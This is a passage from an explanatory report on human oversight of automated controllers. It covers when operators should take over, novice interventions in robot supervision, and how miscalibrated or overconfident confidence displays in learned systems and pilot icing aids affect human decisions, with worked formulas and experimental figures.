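This method suits repeated decisions better than single emergencies. The cue appeared just after people had made at least two poor choices, so it mainly helped them with later choices. If a driver faces only one failure on a motorway, the software has no pattern to detect. The method also requires knowing whether the person or the machine is more likely to succeed, which the experimenters had arranged in advance.

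Showing less can also reduce the work of reading a display. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, that predicts how a cue would affect a person's reliance and uses that prediction to determine whether to show it. When Taylor showed fighter pilots a display for an aircraft that flew itself in simulated dogfights, some asked to see the aircraft's assessment of the fight only when it was losing. The software revised its estimates several times a second, so the designers had to slow the displayed changes so pilots could follow them.

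Block (2013), in *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization*, tested a display that showed uncertainty and removed less relevant items as the user's workload rose. Twenty-four volunteers acted as dispatchers who watched a scene for threats while doing a second task. They responded faster and more accurately with this display than with a standard one. Either the added uncertainty information or the reduced clutter could explain the improvement. The display also showed uncertainty about sensor data, not about whether an automated controller could handle the situation.

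### When the person does worse than the machine

A prompt can make people intervene without improving the outcome. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot behaved identically for everyone until they intervened. The researchers afterwards ran the simulation forward and compared how much of the tunnel the robot covered with how much it covered when nobody intervened.

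The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with some experience of robotics and the 5 with a lot. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. The robot covered more ground with help from either experienced group than alone. With help from novices, it did not cover significantly more (p = 0.13), and in some cases it covered less.

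Timing was only part of the difference. In one tunnel, novices and people with intermediate experience sent the robot into a narrow passage where it would struggle, while experts directed it away from trouble. In another, the robot did better on average alone than with human help. It made its one serious mistake near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this.

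Novices did not seem to know that their help was poor. On average, they rated their confidence in their interventions 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experts and 4.2 for the intermediate group, although only 19 people answered. Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. A request could have stopped novices from intervening too soon, but it would not have shown them where to send the robot. Jiang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which novices ignored a robot's reports of its own confidence.

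The comparison between groups is tentative because it included only five experts. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the p-values are probably too low. But the general problem is common. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

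A short formula shows what a prompt needs to achieve. Let Δ be the extra share of cases in which the prompt makes people take over. Let h be the share of those cases in which the person succeeds, and m the share in which the machine would have succeeded. Then

change in success rate = Δ × (h − m).

In the drone experiment, the written message raised manual inspection in the storm by about 41 percentage points compared with no cue. People were right about 88 percent of the time when they inspected by hand, compared with 50 percent for the machine. The formula predicts a gain of 0.41 × (0.88 − 0.50), or about 16 points, and the actual difference was 12. The novices in the tunnels were about as accurate as the machine, so prompting them to intervene more often would have achieved little. When people are less accurate than the machine, a more persuasive prompt does more harm.

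The same display should therefore lead different people to act at different points. If all failures are equally bad and taking over has no downside of its own, a person should take over when the machine's confidence falls below their own chance of success. An expert who would succeed 90 percent of the time should take over when a calibrated display shows 85 percent, while a novice who would succeed 60 percent of the time should wait until it shows less than 60 percent. Novices who overrate their own skill will take over too soon even if they read the display correctly.

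The person's success rate when the machine is unsure matters more than their usual rate, and may be much lower. The drone's operators could still see potholes in the storm because the researchers had designed the images that way. But fog on a motorway blinds the driver as well as the sensors, and drivers perform worst when they have just looked up from a tablet. Few systems take this into account. Moghaddam and Alipour found that only 10 of the 50 works they reviewed modelled any uncertainty about the human.

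An early display can prompt people to take over, and it can also raise h. The heartbeat display in fog probably raised h by making drivers more aware of the traffic before the alarm.

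## What happens when the displayed confidence is itself wrong?

The displays in the fog experiment and in Hopkins's study were accurate by design, so neither shows how people cope with a wrong one. Li, Yang and colleagues point out in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) that researchers often assume displayed confidence is well calibrated, although in many real systems it isn't.

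Experimenters have a good reason to show accurate confidence, since they can't study how people use accurate information without supplying it. But their results then describe a display at its best. Marusich, Files and colleagues write in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army's research laboratory, that confidence measures help people adjust their trust only if accurate measures exist.

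### Why an unfamiliar situation can look safe

A learned controller's confidence depends on the same training data as its actions, so it is least trustworthy in situations that the data did not cover. Suppose software gives each camera image a score, z, for how clear the road ahead looks, and converts the score into a probability with a standard formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In training, the scores ran from −3 to 3, so the highest confidence was about 95 percent. Then low sun on a wet road produces an image unlike any in the training set, with a score of 8, which the formula converts to 99.97 percent confidence. That confidence depends on how far the image is from the boundary between "clear" and "not clear", not on how far it is from the training images, so an unfamiliar image can be on the wrong side of the boundary and still get high confidence. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew,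 2026) cites work from 2017 showing that neural networks can give anomalous inputs high confidence.

The confidence may also measure the wrong thing. Many robots learn by imitating demonstrations, and the probability such a robot assigns to an action reflects how well the action fits the demonstrations, not whether the task will succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) describes how, as a result, a robot that has missed its grasp can keep assigning high probability to its actions.

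Comparing several models is supposed to reveal unfamiliar situations, because the models should disagree about them. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The test used a learned model to forecast 50 steps ahead and measured how much five predictors disagreed. When a forecast began in an unfamiliar state, the predictors disagreed strongly at first. Their disagreement then fell quickly to the level seen in familiar states, even as the forecast moved further from what the simulated body would really have done.

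Berger and colleagues think the model's forecasts drift back towards situations that were common in training, where the predictors agree. They call the evidence for this qualitative, but they did measure a gap between disagreement and error. An operator watching a display based on such a forecast would see confidence dip and recover, and might reasonably conclude that the trouble had passed. The problem is worst for displays that forecast far ahead. The model's error in unfamiliar states shrank when it received a fresh observation at every step.

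### How far off recent estimates are

An uncertainty estimate can correctly rank moments by risk but misstate how large the risk is. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published model of a four-legged walking robot. The model estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement among five predictors. For forecasts of 100 time steps, or two seconds, the correlation between the ranking by disagreement and the ranking by actual error was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. But the errors were far larger than the disagreement implied. Only 4.6 percent were within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68 percent expected from a well-calibrated estimate.

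Part of the cause was that the software was designed to feed the average of the five predictions back to all five predictors at each step, which kept them from drifting apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the figure rose to 33 percent. Rescaling the disagreement to match past errors corrected the share within one standard deviation but not the share within two, so large errors remained more common than the estimate implied. These results came from ordinary walking, possibly on data the model had trained on. A designer could use such an estimate to show that the controller is less certain than it was a moment ago, but should not display it as a percentage.

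Calibration gets worse as conditions change. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) started with predicted ranges that contained a robot's next state 90 percent of the time. As conditions moved further from those in the calibration data, that figure fell to 82, 69 and finally 55 percent, so the ranges were wrong 45 percent of the time instead of the stated 10 percent. Giving more weight to the old cases that most resembled the new conditions brought the figure back to about 91 percent. This correction doesn't work when something happens for the first time, because no old cases resemble it.

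*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a robot controller that declines to act when its options look too risky. Its error limit still held for objects and tasks that were missing from the calibration data, but failed when noise exceeded the calibrated range. The median violation rate was 4.4 percent at the top of that range, 8.7 percent with 25 percent more noise, and 11.2 percent with 50 percent more.

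*SUPER-AD* (2025) reports large calibration errors in driving systems that plan a path directly from camera images. In some failures, the system assigned high "drivable" confidence to undrivable areas and planned a path towards them.

Some kinds of novelty are much easier to detect than others. Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated lunar landing. Several detectors reliably picked up corrupted sensor readings and sudden switches in conditions. Delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to its controls were hard to detect. A delayed reading looks normal because it was normal when it was taken. Each detector also has its own weakness. One adds up small deviations over time, which suits lasting changes but can miss a brief fault.

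*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a controller for local power networks that separates uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to unfamiliar conditions. When the second kind is high, the controller switches to a fallback, which helped it stay within the network's limits. The fallback is also software, so the experiment did not test whether a person would respond well to the same signal.

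### Pilots with the wrong diagnosis

Sarter and Schroeder tested what happens when pilots receive wrong information. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes their experiment. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The displayed information was right 70 percent of the time.

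| Information | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Inaccurate information raised the stall rate from 30 percent to 89 percent, while accurate information lowered it only to 18 percent. If these rates hold for all icing approaches, an aid that is right 70 percent of the time would lead to stalls on about 39 percent of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), compared with 30 percent without the aid. This estimate is rough because the groups were small and the published chart does not separate the two displays.

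Wrong information did the most harm with the command display and in icing conditions that the pilots did not know well. Both findings make sense if pilots catch an error by comparing the aid's diagnosis with what they see and feel. A pilot with a command display gets an instruction and no diagnosis to compare, and a pilot in unfamiliar icing does not know what to expect. Pilots may also have little evidence to check a diagnosis against. In a survey by the same research programme, 93 percent of 386 airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but they cannot always see the tail.

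Bragg and colleagues recommend a command display when a pilot must act at once, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. An imminent stall can be both urgent and very serious, so this advice does not settle which display to use in the hardest cases.

An aid can look more accurate in testing than it will be in the air. Bragg and colleagues' neural network estimated the severity of icing in 230 simulated flights and was off by more than 1 percent only 0.3 percent of the time. They attributed this accuracy mainly to a precise model of the forces on the aircraft's control surfaces, and warned that real aircraft might not provide such precise information. A confidence figure based on those simulations could therefore be far too high in real flight.

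McGuirl and Sarter later tested a confidence display meant to help pilots recognise doubtful advice. It can help only if the displayed confidence falls when the advice is wrong.

### Confidence ten points too high or too low

Li and colleagues deliberately made an AI system's stated confidence wrong. In their first experiment, 126 people identified whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw the system's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. In the table, misuse means adopting wrong advice, disuse means rejecting correct advice, and the last column is how much people's accuracy improved after seeing the advice.

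| Average confidence | People who noticed it was wrong | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | Not applicable | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Displaying confidence that was ten points too high or too low removed about 40 percent of the benefit of having the system. Most people thought the displayed confidence was about right, and they trusted the system about equally in all three groups.

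They had little chance of noticing, because they practised on ten photographs and weren't given the correct answers. Even with the answers, they could have learned little from ten cases, since a system that is right 80 percent of the time will get seven or fewer right out of ten about one time in three. A person would need to see about 100 cases and remember the results to distinguish 80 percent accuracy from 70 percent fairly reliably.

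Operators of a learned controller would find it even harder to correct for wrong confidence. In this experiment, the displayed confidence was too high or too low by a similar amount throughout, so an operator who noticed could adjust for it. A learned controller may be well calibrated on hundreds of ordinary days and overconfident only in unfamiliar situations. After those ordinary days, the operator has good reason to believe the displayed confidence, even when it is wrong.

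### When false reassurance outweighs the warnings

A display that flags some failures but shows high confidence during others can help or harm overall. In an invented example, operators without a display catch 60 percent of failures. With one, they catch 95 percent of the failures it flags but only 40 percent of the rest, because they watch less closely when it shows high confidence.

Let r be the share of failures that operators catch without a display, a the share of flagged failures that they catch with one, and b the share of unflagged failures that they catch with one. If the display flags a share f of all failures, operators who have it catch fa + (1 − f)b. This is more than r when f(a − b) > r − b, and so, as long as a is larger than b, when

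f > (r − b) / (a − b).

With the figures above, the threshold is (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 36 percent.

| Failures flagged | Failures caught with the display | Failures caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 60% |
| 36% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |

The result depends heavily on b, for which there is the least evidence. If the display makes operators so relaxed that they catch only 10 percent of unflagged failures, it must flag 59 percent of failures to be worth having. If operators stay just as watchful, b equals r and every flagged failure is a gain. Drivers with green capability bars anticipated fewer conflicts than drivers without them, which suggests that b can be lower than r.

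The same formula gives a threshold for the icing aid, with accurate information in place of flagged failures. Pilots avoided a stall on 70 percent of approaches without the aid, 82 percent with accurate information and 11 percent with inaccurate information, so the accuracy the aid needs to break even is (0.70 − 0.11) / (0.82 − 0.11), or about 83 percent. The threshold is high because inaccurate information led pilots towards the wrong response, as well as making them less watchful.

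Suppose a controller's confidence hardly reacts to novelty, so its display flags 80 percent of failures with ordinary causes, such as fog, but only 5 percent of failures with novel causes. In its first year, the controller has 70 ordinary failures and 30 novel ones. The developers then train it on more fog, and ordinary failures fall to 10.

| | First year | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 70 | 10 |
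| Novel failures | 30 | 30 |
| Share flagged | 57.5% | 24% |
| Missed with the display | 28 | 19 |
| Missed without it | 40 | 16 |

The display prevents about 12 missed failures in the first year, but after the training the unchanged display causes about three. At these rates, it does more harm than good once novel causes account for more than about 58 percent of failures. Training tends to remove the failures that developers have already seen, so a display that passed its tests can become harmful as the controller improves. Similarly, an alarm rule in the power-grid competition worked less well with a better controller.

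An organisation can estimate f by checking its records for failures that occurred while the displayed confidence was high. It should treat the result as optimistic, because the records cannot include failures from causes that have yet to appear. It should also count serious failures separately, because a display that flags 90 percent of minor faults and no serious ones would easily pass a test that counted all failures equally.

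### Measuring familiarity separately

One technical remedy is to measure how familiar a situation is instead of relying on the controller's own probabilities. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots by assigning a random string of +1s and −1s to each moment in a set of successful demonstrations, then training a small network to predict the strings. Because the strings are random, the network's best prediction for a situation that occurs n times is the average of n coin flips. The square of that average has an expected value of 1/n, so a situation that occurred once scores about 1, and one that occurred 100 times scores about 0.01.

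The score also depends on the stage of the task, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. The score is then converted into a probability of success using a record of successes and failures. In simulated tasks, handing over to an expert when this probability was low led to more successes than never handing over.

The method assumes that familiar situations are the ones likely to go well, which is reasonable for a robot that learned only from successes. Its weakness is likely to be false alarms. Huang and colleagues note that earlier novelty detectors can easily mistake new scenes and new instructions for anomalies when a robot does many kinds of work. If most unfamiliar situations are harmless, operators will stop paying attention to a display based on familiarity, as they would with any other unreliable alarm.

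### Telling operators what the estimate cannot detect

The closest test of this remedy is the second experiment by Li and colleagues, with another 126 people. Before practising, participants learned whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also found out whether each practice answer was correct and how accurate the system had been overall. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated system then recognised that it was miscalibrated, compared with just over a quarter before.

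People's decisions hardly improved. With the overconfident system, misuse fell from 41 to 32 percent, but disuse rose from 73 to 80 percent, and the gain in accuracy did not change significantly (8.0 points compared with 7.2). With the underconfident system, neither rate changed significantly. People trusted the system's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as before. The wording may have contributed, because the researchers illustrated overconfidence with a system that claims 90 percent and achieves 70, a gap twice as large as the real one.

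Telling people that a system is overconfident gives them a reason to doubt everything it produces. Describing its particular weaknesses should work better, and Moghaddam and Alipour report that general descriptions of how an AI system behaves help people choose when to rely on it. Hopkins's drivers, for example, used the junction as a warning because they knew the steering could go wrong there.

A list of weaknesses can't include those nobody has discovered. Designers can partly compensate by describing what the estimate measures. A driver who knows that the gauge responds only to visibility can work out that it will not react to a missing lane marking or a fallen tree, even if the manual mentions neither.

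Operators may forget that the displayed confidence can be wrong, or learn it too late. Marusich and colleagues describe evidence that people's trust lags behind changes in a system's reliability and that failures affect trust more than successes do. A driver who read a warning about the display may no longer act on it after six months without problems.

### Showing the data behind the figure

Displays could also show the raw readings beside the confidence figure, so that operators can notice when the two do not fit. Researchers do not seem to have tested this directly, by giving some operators a wrong confidence figure alone and others the same figure with the readings. Indirect evidence suggests that whether this helps depends on how easily people can check. Moghaddam and Alipour found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking easy compared with doing the task.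 Students in the simulated chemical plant had time to check the alarm and checked it well. Drivers facing silent failures had only seconds, and the boxes on their display did not clearly help them.

Raw readings can also be hard to interpret. Ice thickness on a wing is easy to show, but Bragg and colleagues consider it a poor guide to how badly the aircraft will fly, because the shape and position of the ice matter too. A loss of airspeed is closer to what the pilot needs to know, but a long downdraft can cause a similar loss. A pilot would need several readings together and time to think about them.

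The order in which people see information may matter as much as its content. Marusich and colleagues cite a study of computer aids for searching images, in which people missed fewer targets if they searched for themselves before seeing the aid's marks. A plant operator with ten minutes to act could form an opinion from the readings before seeing the controller's confidence, but a driver would not have time.

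Raw readings can reveal an error in the displayed confidence only if they come from a different source than the confidence figure. If a tank's pressure sensor freezes at a normal value, the controller's confidence stays high and the raw reading beside it also looks normal. To notice the fault, the operator would need a second sensor, or at least a display of when the reading last changed.
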